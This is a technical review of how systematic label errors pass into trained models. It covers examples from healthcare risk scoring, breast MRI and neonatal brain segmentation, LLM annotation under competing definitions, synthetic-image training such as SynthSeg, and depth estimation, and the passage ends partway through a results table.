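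Scoring the program against its own labels would have missed the bias, because the program predicted costs well for both groups (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024, *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*). Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias only when they compared the scores with a second label, illness.

They calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. These figures compare the existing selection with a hypothetical one in which equally sick patients are treated alike, so they don't show what would happen if developers retrained the program on a particular measure of illness.

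In a separate test of retraining, Obermeyer and colleagues built several alternative predictors. According to NIHCM's *Research Insights*, they judged each by how much it reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at the same score. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) cites the study as evidence that training on the true outcome instead of a proxy reduces racial inequities.

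*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) reports a similar result using AEquity, a measure that compares how learnable different groups' data are. Among patients with high predicted costs, Black and White patients differed by 0.47 on this measure. Among patients with many predicted chronic conditions, the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero. But changing the label from costs to chronic conditions did not remove the difference among lower-risk patients.

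The number of chronic conditions is itself a proxy for health needs. Mhasawade and colleagues work out when a second proxy can expose bias in the first. Suppose the second proxy reflects true needs and, among people with equal needs, does not depend on their group. If two groups with the same risk score differ on this proxy, their true needs must differ. Finding no difference is weaker evidence, because a noisy proxy can hide a real difference in needs. If the second proxy is also biased, a difference on it could come from bias in either the risk score or the proxy.

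That last case may apply here, since doctors can only record the illnesses they find. Black patients in the sample had fewer outpatient visits a year than White patients (4.31 against 4.94) despite being sicker. If fewer visits lead to fewer diagnoses, cost and the count of illnesses share an error that understates Black patients' needs, and the real bias is larger than the comparison shows. Laboratory tests are a partly independent reference because they can reveal an illness that no doctor has diagnosed. Black patients' average HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, was 6.4%, compared with 5.9% for White patients.

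The inputs matter as well as the labels. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts arrests as a proxy for crime. If two people have the same arrest record, the one from the more heavily policed neighbourhood has probably committed fewer offences but is more likely to be arrested again. Adding neighbourhood as an input can therefore improve the model's predictions of arrest while worsening its predictions of crime.

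They prove that leaving out such an input improves predictions of the true outcome if the input's correlations with the proxy and with the true outcome, given the other inputs, have opposite signs. The proof assumes that the prediction is linear in that input. If the proxy differs from the true outcome only by independent random error, extra inputs generally help. The results of a two-definition test therefore apply only to the inputs its models received, because removing an input could change how much bias the models inherit.

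### A biased ruler for breast tumours

MAMA-MIA, a public collection of breast MRI scans from 1,506 patients, contains two outlines of each tumour. Sixteen radiologists produced the expert outlines, and a network trained on other data produced the automatic ones. *Who Does Your Algorithm Fail?* (Parikh, Das and Feragen, 2025) measured how well the two agree. The average Dice score was 0.808 for patients aged about 40 or younger and 0.861 for those over 55. The gap remained after adjusting for which of the four source collections each scan came from.

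The automatic labels were therefore worse for younger patients, at least by the experts' standard. To test whether a model would inherit this bias, the same researchers trained networks on 349 patients from each of three age groups and reported the results in *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025).

| Training labels | Reference labels | Dice, youngest | Dice, middle | Dice, oldest | Age gap |
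|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Expert | 0.730 | 0.733 | 0.770 | 0.0399 |
| Expert | Automatic | 0.694 | 0.710 | 0.750 | 0.0559 |
| Automatic | Expert | 0.680 | 0.713 | 0.746 | 0.0661 |
| Expert, with good automatic labels swapped in for the youngest | Expert | 0.732 | 0.738 | 0.774 | 0.0419 |
| Expert, with good automatic labels swapped in for the oldest | Expert | 0.730 | 0.732 | 0.787 | 0.0571 |

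The top two rows describe the same predictions and differ only in the reference labels. The age gap was 40% larger with the automatic labels. Parikh and colleagues call this the "biased ruler" effect. Anyone who had only the automatic labels would have overestimated the model's bias against younger patients.

Measured against the expert outlines, the gap was 66% larger for the model trained on automatic labels than for the one trained on expert labels. Training on the automatic labels lowered Dice by 0.051 for the youngest patients and by about 0.02 for the other two groups. The model performed worst on the group with the least accurate labels, as we would expect if it had inherited their errors.

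The swapping experiments make this result less certain. The researchers replaced expert labels with automatic ones for one age group at a time and report no meaningful effect on the gap. But replacing the oldest patients' labels raised the gap to 0.0571, a slightly larger rise than the one they attribute to the biased ruler. The gap rose because the oldest patients' score improved, not because the youngest patients' score fell.

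The experiment used one fixed random seed, so the 0.017 change in the gap could be due to either the swap or chance. If it was chance, the increase of 0.026 after training on automatic labels is only about one and a half times as large as a change that chance can produce. Running several seeds for each condition would help settle the question.

The swaps also tested very little bias. The researchers replaced a label only if two experts had rated the automatic outline "good" and it closely matched the expert outline, with a Dice score of at least 0.80. A model can't inherit much error from labels that contain so little, so the experiment does not show what replacing poor labels would have done.

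As a two-definition test, the study is incomplete because it does not report how the model trained on automatic labels scored against those labels, or how closely the two models agreed with each other. It also has no signed measure of error. The automatic outlines might be too small for younger patients, or miss some tumours altogether, and the age gap alone does not show whether the model repeated the same kind of error.

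Even with expert labels for both training and testing, a gap of 0.0399 remained. Giving each age group the same number of easy and hard cases only reduced it to 0.0361. Parikh and colleagues conclude that younger patients' tumours are harder to learn. But dense breast tissue can also hide a tumour's edge from radiologists, so some of the remaining gap may come from errors in the expert labels. The dataset can't be used to detect errors that the experts and the automatic network share.

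Testing against biased labels can also make a model look fairer as it becomes less fair. In their 2026 experiments on photographs, Parikh and colleagues increased the share of shrunken outlines among women from 50% to 75%. The gap between men and women in intersection over union rose from 5.5 to 17.0 points when measured against the original labels, but fell from 11.4 to 10.0 points against the altered ones. The majority rule explains this difference, because with three quarters of the women's outlines too small, the model also drew small outlines for women and so agreed with most of the altered labels.

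Corrected labels can sometimes show that a model must have repeated label errors, even without a second model for comparison. RVL-CDIP is a collection of 400,000 scanned documents used to test document classifiers. Larson and Leach (2026) reviewed all of them in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* and found that about 10.5% of the labels were wrong, from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters. The best reported model agrees with 98.8% of the test labels. If the test set has the same error rate as the whole collection, this model must repeat the wrong label for at least 9.3% of the test documents, or almost nine tenths of the label errors.

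Some of that agreement may come from memorised wrong labels rather than a learned pattern, because about 35% of the test documents have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set. Larson and Leach also retrained 13 models on a corrected collection, and the models' accuracy rose by 0.9 to 2.9 points. But they corrected several defects at once, so the gain does not isolate the effect of correcting the labels.

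### Competing definitions in a prompt

Researchers can use a language model to produce a second set of labels cheaply. They write a definition of, say, terrorism into the prompt and ask the model which news reports fit it. But the model may rely on what it learned about terrorism in pretraining instead of the definition, in which case two different definitions would produce much the same labels.

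*Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this happens. Three language models, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B and Claude Sonnet 5, labeled the same texts under each of 25 published definitions of six concepts. The models could include a text, exclude it or call it indeterminate. *Definition sensitivity* is the share of texts whose label changes between two competing definitions, averaged over all pairs.

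Wording alone can change a model's answers, so the researchers also paraphrased seven of the definitions without changing their rules. The *paraphrase floor* is the share of labels that changed between two wordings of the same definition. Like repeated seeds, it shows how much the labels vary when the rules stay the same.

| Concept | Definition sensitivity, range over three models | Paraphrase floor, range over three models |
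|---|---|---|
| Protest | 39.5–47.1% | 5.6–12.0% |
| Assassination | 40.3–53.7% | 11.7–15.2% |
| Terrorism | 22.1–41.1% | 10.9–13.9% |
| Climate contrarianism | 19.9–30.4% | 7.6–11.8% |
| Fake news | 14.3–61.0% | 4.9–22.2% |
| Hate speech | 2.9–5.0% | 1.4–2.2% |

Definition sensitivity was 1.8 to 7.0 times the paraphrase floor for every concept and model, so the definitions affected the labels. The concepts are harder to compare with one another. The researchers deliberately included borderline cases of protest and assassination, so more of those labels could depend on the definition. For hate speech, no model classified more than 3.3% of the texts as hate speech under any definition, so few labels could change.

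The figure of 61.0% for fake news is misleading. Claude Sonnet 5 received the texts in batches of up to 50 and usually gave every text in a batch the same label. When the researchers reran one of these batches with the same prompt, all 50 labels changed. The 600 texts therefore provided only about 12 independent observations.

When Claude Sonnet 5 received the same assassination prompt again, 12.2% of its labels changed, almost exactly its paraphrase floor of 12.1%. Rewording the prompt may therefore have added nothing to the model's ordinary variation on this concept. The check covered only four batches of protest and assassination texts, so these figures are approximate.

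The study also compares labels made under two definitions, where the direction of change can be predicted. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, tightened its definition between 2021 and 2024 by excluding labour strikes, among other changes. Under the newer definition, the share of texts that counted as protests fell by 7.3 percentage points with Gemma, 8.5 with Qwen and 1.7 with Claude Sonnet 5. Gemma changed 264 labels from "include" to "exclude" and only 10 in the other direction, as expected under a stricter rule.

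Another pair of definitions can be used to check whether the models are logically consistent. One counts assassination attempts and the other only successful killings, so any text that fits the narrower definition must also fit the broader one. The models mostly followed the definitions, but they excluded under the broader definition 4.5–9.6% of the texts they had included under the narrower one.

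Mamaev and colleagues showed that a definition affects the labels a language model assigns, which is the first half of the two-definition test, but they did not train any models on these labels. Whether a classifier trained on them would inherit the difference depends on how well the text predicts it. The exclusion of strikes should be easy to learn, because reports of strikes usually mention them.

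### Auditing a single set of labels

Most datasets have only one set of labels. *Confident learning* looks for errors in them by treating a model's own predictions as the second set. The 2026 study by Parikh and colleagues adapts the method to segmentation and uses it to compare groups of people. It has five steps:

1. Divide the images into five parts. Train a network on four parts and have it predict the fifth, rotating until every image has a prediction from a network that did not see its label.
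2. For each class, average the probability that the networks give to that class over all the pixels with that label. This average is the threshold for a confident prediction.
3. Assign each pixel to the most probable class among those that exceed their thresholds. If none does, use the most probable class.
4. Mark a pixel as a suspected error if its label differs from a confident prediction.
5. Count the suspected errors in each direction, and compare the groups.

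A pixel is *excess* if the label includes it and the network confidently leaves it out, and *deficit* if the reverse is true. For each image, the directional rate is

DR = (excess − deficit) / U

where U is the number of pixels in the label, the network's outline or both. Suppose an annotator's outline contains 800 pixels, and the network confidently includes those 800 and another 200 around them. The deficit is 200 and U is 1,000, so DR = −0.2, which suggests that the label is too small. The *label error rate* adds excess and deficit instead of subtracting them, so it measures how common suspected errors are in either direction.

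In the photographs, the label error rate for women rose from 3.1% with the original outlines to 15.0% when the researchers made half of the women's outlines too small. For men it stayed near 3%. The directional rate for women was −6.1%, and the negative sign correctly indicated that the outlines were too small. When the researchers enlarged outlines instead, the rate was positive. Making the networks more or less confident hardly affected the results, because the thresholds changed with the probabilities.

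The method became less sensitive as the bias got worse. The true gap between men and women was largest, at 21.0 points, when all of the women's outlines were too small. But the directional rate weakened to −2.9% in that case, and the error rate over all the images was 3.1%, compared with 7.6% when half of the women's outlines were too small and 2.1% when the labels were unaltered.

If each label is f(x) + b(x) + ε, where f(x) is the correct value, b(x) is the systematic error and ε is random error, an ideal model trained on the labels predicts f(x) + b(x). Subtracting its prediction from the label leaves only ε. Comparing labels with predictions can therefore reveal a systematic error only where the model has not learned it, for example because enough similar images have correct labels. Holding out each image's label during training does not help, because the model learns the same error from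 the other images' labels.

Comparing predictions with accurate labels makes the bias visible again. When Parikh and colleagues compared the same kind of predictions with the original outlines, the error rate was 18.4% for women and 2.2% for men. The directional rate for women changed sign, to +18.0%, because the reference outlines were now larger than the network's. A hospital with only one set of labels could run the same test on a small sample of carefully checked scans.

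The audit can also give false alarms, since a network may disagree with a correct label because the image is difficult. In a collection of skin-lesion photographs, the label error rate was 27.2% for darker skin and 13.9% for lighter skin before the researchers altered anything. Some of that difference may be annotation bias, but the audit cannot separate it from the effects of lower contrast or other difficulties. The audit can also miss small errors. In microscope images of cells, one style of outline was about 4% larger than the other, and assigning the larger style to one group barely changed that group's error rate.

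To correct the bias, the researchers give the network each image's group during training. The network scales and shifts its internal features differently for each group, so it can learn a different style of outlining for each. For new images, it uses the style of a reference group whose labels seem more accurate. This reduced the true gap from 5.5 to 0.5 points when half of the women's outlines were too small, and from 21.0 to 8.9 points when all of them were.

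Judged by the altered labels alone, this improvement would have looked like a failure. When the true gap fell to 0.5 points, the gap measured against the altered labels rose from 11.5 to 12.0 because the network no longer reproduced their errors.

A simpler method, discarding the suspect labels, sometimes works better. In a smaller experiment with 8,000 training images, ordinary training left a gap of 10.7 points and the group-specific method left a gap of 6.4. Training only on the photographs of men left a gap of only 1.3. This worked well here because a network can apply what it learns from men's faces to women's. It would be riskier if the groups differed more in what the network has to outline.

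Both methods need a group with better labels. When the researchers mixed four annotation styles within both groups, the audit found no difference between the groups, and the group-specific method reduced the gap only from 8.9 to 7.0 points. If all the hospital's annotators draw the hippocampus too large for every patient, no group has accurate labels to use as a reference.

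## How training images are generated from labels

When every annotator makes the same error, developers can keep the labels and replace the real scans with artificial ones. A program generates each artificial scan from a labeled outline, and a network learns to recover the outline from the scan.

SynthSeg, a brain-segmentation network that comes with FreeSurfer, works this way. Billot, Greve and colleagues (*SynthSeg*, 2021) designed it because networks trained on one kind of scan often fail on another, and hospitals use many kinds. Its tolerance of imperfect labels was a useful side effect.

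### SynthSeg's generator

SynthSeg starts with 1,020 label templates, three-dimensional maps that assign every voxel of a head to a structure. People outlined 20 of them by hand. FreeSurfer produced the other 1,000 from scans of young adults and of older people, some with Alzheimer's disease. Each training step makes one new scan:

1. Pick a template at random, then rotate, stretch, shift and warp it.
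2. Draw a random average brightness and a random spread for each structure, and give every voxel a brightness from its structure's bell curve.
3. Multiply the image by a smooth random field, which imitates the uneven brightness of real scans, and change the contrast by raising all the values to a random power.
4. Blur the image and reduce its resolution in one direction, as if a scanner had taken thick or widely spaced slices, then resample it to 1 mm voxels.
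5. Have the network segment the image, and score the result against the deformed template with a version of Dice.

The program draws new settings for every scan from these ranges:

| Setting | Range |
|---|---|
| Rotation about each axis | −20° to 20° |
| Scaling along each axis | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| Shift along each axis | −30 to 30 mm |
| Strength of the local warp (standard deviation on a coarse grid) | 0 to 4 mm |
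| Average brightness of each structure | 0 to 255, the full scale |
| Spread of brightness within a structure (standard deviation) | 0 to 35 |
| Power that changes the contrast | About two thirds of values between 0.53 and 1.88 |
| Slice spacing | 1 to 9 mm |
| Slice thickness | 1 mm up to the slice spacing |

The network trained for 300,000 steps, so each template produced almost 300 different scans on average. Training took about a week on one graphics processor. The network never trained on a real scan, but the researchers used a few real scans to choose the settings and the final version.

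The generator can generate only structures that are labeled in the templates. Heads also contain skin, bone and eyes, so Billot and colleagues used another program to add labels for these. They removed the added labels half the time, because analysts receive many research scans with the skull already removed. They also pasted in areas of damaged white matter, which are common in old age.

### Domain randomisation

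Many of these scans look unlike anything a scanner would produce, because the program draws each structure's brightness independently. Fluid can be brighter than bone in one image and darker in the next. This is *domain randomisation*, which varies the generated data more widely than real data vary, so that real data fall within the range. Billot and colleagues took the idea from work on controlling robotic arms and detecting cars. A network trained this way has to recognise structures by their edges, shapes and positions, because a structure such as the hippocampus has no consistent shade of grey for it to learn.

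Making the images more realistic made the network worse. When Billot and colleagues retrained it for each type of scan, with brightness and resolution typical of that type, Dice fell by an average of 2.6 points out of 100. Restricting the average brightness to 50–200 and the spread to 1–15 lowered Dice by 2.1 points, probably because some real scans then fell outside the range. Narrowing the original range only slightly made almost no difference. Leaving out the uneven brightness lowered Dice by 3.7 points, and leaving out the deformations lowered it by 4.3.

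The next table compares SynthSeg with a network of the same design that Billot and colleagues trained on real scans of one common MRI type, T1. That network cannot segment the scan types in the last two rows.

| Test scans | Reference labels | Dice, trained on real scans | Dice, SynthSeg |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1, from the same collection as the 20 manual templates | Manual | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| T1, from another collection, skull erased | Manual | 0.82 | 0.86 |
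| T1, older people | FreeSurfer | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| FLAIR (another MRI type), 5 mm slices | FreeSurfer | – | 0.78 |
| CT, 3 mm slices | FreeSurfer | – | 0.76 |

Training on generated images instead of real ones lowered Dice by 0.03 on familiar scans. Some of this drop may be a real loss of accuracy, since generated images lack some of the detail in real scans. But the comparison in the first row also favours a network that copies its annotators, because the same people drew the outlines used for training and testing. The experiment cannot separate these two explanations.

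### Why the outline and the image agree

In ordinary training, an annotator looks at a real scan x and draws a label map s. The ideal model learns how annotators respond to such a scan, including their errors. SynthSeg reverses the order. It first draws s from its collection of deformed templates, with probability p(s), and then makes a scan from it, with probability G(x|s), where G is the generator. By Bayes' rule, the ideal model for these pairs is

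p(s|x) ∝ p(s) G(x|s)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The model favours label maps that are common among the templates and that would be likely to produce the scan in front of it. Older programs apply the same rule directly by searching for the best label map for each new scan, which takes about 15 minutes. SynthSeg's network learns the answer in advance and needs about ten seconds. It only approximates the formula, partly because its Dice loss rewards overlap rather than correct probabilities.

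The formula separates two kinds of label error. The first is a mismatch between an outline and its scan, such as an outline that runs outside the visible edge. These errors disappear because training doesn't use the original scan, and G generates a new one that fits the outline. If a hospital attached every outline to the wrong patient's scan, ordinary training would fail, but SynthSeg's training would not change. The second kind, errors in the collection of shapes, p(s), remains. If every template lacked the tail of the hippocampus, the network would never be trained on a complete hippocampus.

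Because of this separation, Billot and colleagues could use 1,000 automatic label maps, which they say researchers generally avoid for training because the maps contain errors. Adding them to the 20 manual templates raised Dice by about 2 points on scans of older and ill people. The gain was 4.7 points in the 30 people whose fluid-filled ventricles were largest for their head size, since the manual templates included few brains like theirs. However, FreeSurfer made both the automatic maps and the reference labels for these tests, so part of the gain could come from learning FreeSurfer's typical shapes, including any that are wrong.

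Another of their tests also cannot detect a constant bias. They measured how much smaller the hippocampus was in 50 people with Alzheimer's disease than in 50 healthy people, in standard deviations of its volume. SynthSeg gave 1.40 on T1 scans and FreeSurfer gave 1.38. Adding 300 mm³ to every volume would change neither the difference between the groups nor the standard deviation, so a network that overestimated every volume by that amount would get the same score.

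### An edge in one dimension

For example, a row of voxels might have dark tissue on the left and bright tissue on the right, with the true edge at position 50. If the annotator always marks edges two voxels too far to the right, the labeled edge is at 52.

In the real image, the brightness changes at 50, but the label puts the edge at 52. A model trained on real images with this error learns to mark edges two voxels to the right of where they appear. For the other model, the generator draws a new image from the label, with the brightness changing at 52. The image and the label agree, and they still agree when the program moves the template's edge to 40 or 65. This model learns to mark the place where the brightness changes, so it marks the edge in the real image at 50, even though it was never given a correct label for that image.

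This works only if the edge is visible. Suppose that true edges vary between people around an average of 50, with a standard deviation of 3. The annotator's labels, and hence the templates, then vary around 52 with the same standard deviation. Suppose also that noise makes the edge in an image appear at a position e, which differs from the true one by a random error with standard deviation τ. If both distributions are bell curves, the formula gives the ideal model's answer as

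(1 − w) e + 52w, where w = τ² / (τ² + 3²)

The weight w is the influence of the templates. The table gives each ideal model's average answer for people whose true edge is at 50.

| Edge in the image | τ | w | Trained on generated images | Trained on real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 0.3 | 0.01 | 50.02 | 52 |
| Faint | 3 | 0.50 | 51 | 52 |
| Very faint | 9 | 0.90 | 51.8 | 52 |
| Invisible | – | 1 | 52 | 52 |

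As a structure's edge fades, the model relies more on the shapes it saw in training and again reproduces the annotator's error. Generated images should therefore help most where a structure contrasts clearly with its surroundings, and not at all where it has the same brightness as its neighbour and no edge is visible. Researchers later tested this argument directly on brain scans of newborns.

Deforming the templates more strongly weakens their influence, which reduces the systematic error but can add a larger random one. If the generated edges had a standard deviation of 9 instead of 3, w for the faint edge would fall from 0.50 to 0.10, and the average answer would move from 51 to 50.2. The bias would almost disappear, but the model would follow the noise in each image more closely, and its expected squared error over the whole population would rise from 5.5 to 7.4.

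### Errors in the generator

The edge example assumes that the generator places edges where a real scanner would. If it doesn't, the generator introduces a systematic error of its own.

In fluorescence microscopy, a single glowing molecule appears as a blurred spot far wider than the molecule, and the task is to find its exact position. People cannot label such positions precisely, but a program can choose a position and generate an image from it by spreading the light as a lens would and adding noise. If the real lens shifts the centre of each spot 15 nanometres to the right and the simulated lens does not, a network trained on the simulated spots will place every real molecule 15 nanometres too far to the right. Simulating more images would not remove this error, which comes from the simulated lens rather than from an annotator.

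It is harder to write explicit rules for how everything looks in microscope images of stained tissue. The alternative is a learned generator that makes images from label maps. Billot and colleagues cite a 2020 method for outlining cell nuclei as an example.

SynthSeg had a similar problem with the heart. The manual templates labelled only seven parts of the heart and its vessels, and left the lungs, bones and other surroundings blank. Billot and colleagues filled the blank areas by sorting the voxels of the real scans into groups of similar brightness, and split each labelled part in two the same way. The network reached Dice scores from 0.81 to 0.94. But the sorting brings some information from the real scan back into the template. If an annotator's outline included a rim of brighter tissue, the sorting could make that rim a separate region inside the label, and the network could learn to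 include it, though Billot and colleagues did not test for this.

### Rendered faces and annotators' conventions

Computer graphics can produce synthetic photographs for training, much as SynthSeg's generator produces synthetic scans. In *Fake it till you make it*, Wood, Baltrušaitis and colleagues (2021) built artificial faces from a statistical model of 511 people's head scans, then added random expressions, skin, hair, clothes and lighting. They rendered 100,000 pictures and trained networks to find 68 landmarks, such as the corners of the eyes, and to assign each pixel to a part of the face.

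The renderer has the exact position of each landmark on the three-dimensional head, but annotators of photographs define landmarks differently, so the two sets of labels can differ without either being wrong. Along the jaw, for example, the renderer marks fixed points on the head, while annotators mark the visible outline of the face, which changes as the head turns.

Wood and colleagues therefore added a step they call label adaptation. A second, small network receives only the first network's landmarks, never a photograph, and learns to convert them into the ones that annotators marked. They tested the result on 300W, a collection of real photographs. Errors in the table are percentages of the distance between the outer corners of the eyes.

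| Training pictures | Label adaptation | Error, common photographs | Error, challenging photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rendered | No | 5.61 | 8.43 |
| Rendered | Yes | 3.09 | 4.86 |
| Real | No | 3.44 | 5.71 |
| Real | Yes | 3.37 | 5.77 |

Before adaptation, the network trained on rendered faces appears much less accurate than the one trained on photographs, but after adaptation it is more accurate. Almost half of its apparent error on the common photographs was a consistent difference from the annotators, which the adaptation network could correct without using the image. The network trained on photographs gained almost nothing from adaptation, as we would expect if it had already learned the annotators' conventions from its labels.

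Label adaptation deliberately restores annotators' habits that training on generated images removed. This is useful if the developers want the annotators' convention, and harmful if the convention is an error. A hospital that trained such a step on its oversized outlines would teach the system to draw the hippocampus too large again. The step can restore only habits that depend on the predicted shape, so it would mostly miss those that depend on the image, such as drawing wider outlines on blurred scans.

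Human labels also influenced the collection of faces. Wood and colleagues obtained 27,000 expressions by fitting their face model to photographs with annotated landmarks. Landmarks do not record whether someone is puffing out their cheeks, so that expression was missing until the researchers added an animated sequence to fill such gaps. Even perfect rendering could not have corrected this omission, because it was in p(s).

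The pictures took 48 hours to render on 150 graphics processors. Wood and colleagues estimate that this used about 3,000 kWh of electricity and cost about $7,200, not counting the artists' work on 512 hairstyles and 30 outfits. Realism and variety both mattered. Without hair and clothing, the error on common photographs rose from 3.09 to 3.36. Without blurring, rotating or otherwise altering the pictures during training, it rose from 3.09 to 4.25, which was higher than the error after training on real photographs.

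A later Microsoft project, *DAViD* (Saleh, Aliakbarian and colleagues, 2025), extended the method from landmarks to estimating depth and surface direction and separating people from their background. Saleh and colleagues trained the models entirely on images of synthetic people. They report that the models cost a fraction as much to train and run as large general models of similar accuracy.

### Depth labels from instruments

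In depth estimation, a model predicts how far away each point in a photograph is. The labels usually come from instruments and software, which make systematic errors too. *Depth Anything V2* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2024) describes three: depth sensors misread glass, software that compares two camera views fails on blank walls and repeated patterns, and reconstruction from many photographs fails on moving objects. Labels for real photographs also blur thin objects such as chair legs.

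Yang and colleagues found that models repeat the errors in their labels. On a test of transparent surfaces, the first version of Depth Anything, trained partly on real depth labels, scored 53.5%. For the second version, they replaced all the real labeled images with 595,000 rendered ones, for which the program can compute the distance to every surface, including glass. This version scored 83.6%. They also changed other parts of the training, so the labels may not account for the whole gain.

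In another experiment, they trained two models on the same collection of real photographs, one with the original depth labels and the other with labels predicted by a model that had learned only from rendered images. They then tested how often each model could tell which of two points in a picture was closer. Accuracy was 80.2% with the original labels and 89.7% with the predicted ones. The difference must come from the labels, although it combines the effects of random and systematic errors.

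Even a few real labels seemed to do harm. When Yang and colleagues added a set of real images that made up only 5% of the training data, the predictions lost fine detail. They show this in example pictures but do not report a score.

The two versions scored about the same on older benchmarks. Yang and colleagues blame errors in the reference labels, which are wrong for mirrors and thin objects in one popular benchmark. They built their own test of 2,000 pairs of points, in which people decided which point was closer. The large second version scored 97.1% on it, and the first scored 88.5%. But they chose many of the pairs because four models, including their own, disagreed about them, which could exaggerate differences between models. The second version also did slightly worse on ETH3D, whose depths come from laser measurements, so errors in the reference labels may not explain every result.

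### The gap between generated and real images

Rendered images have exact labels, but they cover a limited range of scenes and look different from photographs. Yang and colleagues describe them as too clean in colour and too orderly in layout. The researchers took several networks that had already learned general visual features from other images and trained them further on rendered images alone. Only the largest network gave satisfactory results on photographs, and even it misjudged clouds and people's heads, which were rare in the rendered scenes.

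They solved this by using the largest network as a teacher. It predicted depth for 62 million unlabelled photographs, and they trained smaller networks only on those predictions. On the test with pairs of points, the smallest network scored 89.8% when trained on rendered images and 95.3% when trained on the teacher's labels. The large one improved only from 96.0% to 97.1%.

With this step, labels are no longer guaranteed to be correct, as they are for rendered images, because the teacher predicts them from real photographs. A smaller student network can inherit the teacher's consistent mistakes. Yang and colleagues reduce the risk by ignoring the tenth of each image where the student disagrees most with the teacher. This should remove isolated mistakes, but not those the student has already learned.

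Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Depth Anything 3*, kept the teacher and trained it on a larger collection of 20 synthetic datasets. Their teacher predicts only relative depth, so they fit each of its predictions d̃ to the available real measurements d by choosing a scale s and a shift t that minimise

Σ (s d̃ + t − d)²

and they exclude measurements that fit badly. The teacher supplies the detail and the instrument supplies the scale. Two numbers per image cannot reproduce a sensor's error on one window. But if the sensor overestimates every distance by 5%, the fitted scale will be 5% too large, and the new labels will contain the whole error.

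Other work confirms that rendered data transfer well when the network already has good visual features. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a depth model built on a network pretrained without labels and then trained on the rendered images used for Depth Anything V2. The model set new records on five benchmarks of real images, except for one measure on one of them.

Adding more rendered images of the same kind improves results little. *D³-Predictor* (2025) reports only marginal gains from increasing the synthetic training set to 75,000 images and attributes this to a lack of variety. Adding real photographs with predicted labels did improve the results. *BRIDGE* (2025) tries to add variety by using a learned generator to make 20 million images from existing depth maps. The generator could turn the depth map of an indoor scene into an outdoor picture, but the pictures were only "largely consistent" with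 their depth maps, so the labels no longer matched the images exactly.

A rule-based generator can also imitate an instrument's faults. *Masked Depth Modeling for Spatial Perception* (2026) describes 10 million samples rendered from 442 indoor scenes. Each sample has a perfect depth map and a second one containing the errors a real depth camera would make. A network trained on both can learn the camera's errors without treating them as correct depths.

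Even with exact rendering, someone must decide what the label measures. A pixel that shows a window has at least two correct depths, one for the glass and one for whatever is visible through it. *Seeing and Seeing Through the Glass* (2025) treats them as separate layers. On the front layer of real scenes, the best existing models order pairs of points correctly by depth only 85–87% of the time. Further training on rendered scenes significantly improved one model on transparent objects.

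As of September 2026, Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image*, still list realism and diversity as the weaknesses of synthetic depth data. These weaknesses are clear in medicine, where real images with exact depth are scarce. *Real-time Monocular 2D and 3D Perception of Endoluminal Scenes* (2026) describes a network for endoscopy, in which a flexible camera inspects the inside of the body. The network performed excellently on synthetic images but often made errors on clinical ones. Its developers then trained a second network that also used 25,000 unlabelled clinical images.

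## Real and synthetic training compared under two label definitions

In *Comprehensive analysis of synthetic learning applied to neonatal brain MRI segmentation*, Valabregue, Girka and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on generated scans prevents a model from inheriting biases in its labels. They trained the same network design on real brain scans of newborns and, separately, on scans generated from the labels. They did both under two definitions of the cortical grey matter, the thin folded sheet on the outside of the brain, one of which gave it 25% more volume than the other. If a model inherits its labels' biases, the versions trained under the two definitions should differ about as much as the two sets of labels do.

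The scans come from the developing Human Connectome Project, which imaged sleeping newborns on a single scanner in London. *The Developing Human Connectome Project Neonatal Data Release* (Edwards, Rueckert and colleagues, 2022) reports 887 scanning sessions from 783 infants. Valabregue and colleagues used 15 sessions for training, spread evenly over ages from 26 to 45 weeks after conception, and 704 for testing, and they counted each session as a subject. Because many infants had more than one session, the test set may contain as few as 600 different babies, and a few of the training babies may appear in it at another age.

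### Two ways to label the cortex

The project's own labels come from Draw-EM, a program described in BioMedIA's *The structural pipeline*. An anatomist labelled a set of newborn brains by hand. Draw-EM warps these labelled brains onto each new scan to estimate the probability that each voxel belongs to each of 87 regions. It then combines these estimates with a model of how bright each region is in that scan. Merging the regions gives nine classes, including grey matter, white matter and the fluid around the brain.

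The other definition uses two surfaces that the project also supplies. A program makes the inner surface by fitting a closed mesh to the edge of the white matter in the existing labels and adjusting it to the brightness of the scan. It then pushes the mesh outwards to the outer edge of the cortex to make the outer surface. Valabregue and colleagues labelled a voxel grey matter if at least half of it lay between the two surfaces. They adjusted the white matter and fluid labels to fit and left all other structures unchanged.

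Draw-EM gives the larger volume, but the difference is easy to miss on a single slice. In a sheet of cortex 1.2 mm thick, for example, 25% more volume adds only 0.3 mm of thickness, which is less than the 0.5 mm width of a voxel.

Both definitions are plausible, but neither is verified anatomy. Draw-EM's developers reported that it may leave out entire folds in 2% of cases. BioMedIA summarises a visual check of 30 scans, in which Draw-EM outlined some tightly folded areas poorly and consistently misplaced the cortex on the inner side of the temporal lobe. *The Developing Human Connectome Project* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) found damaged patches in the surfaces at the top and back of the brain, where the scans have little contrast, and occasional holes caused by errors in the Draw-EM labels. Since the surfaces start from those labels, the two definitions share some errors, and comparing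 them cannot reveal the shared ones.

### Scores under each definition

All the models had the same architecture, and each was trained for six days on one GPU and tested only on real scans. Valabregue and colleagues made the synthetic scans with a rebuilt version of SynthSeg's generator, which they extended for newborns. The table gives Dice scores for grey matter, multiplied by 100.

| Comparison | Trained on real scans | Trained on generated scans |
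|---|---|---|
| Draw-EM version with Draw-EM labels | 95 | 92 |
| Surface version with surface labels | 93 | 86 |
| The two versions with each other | 88 | 94 |

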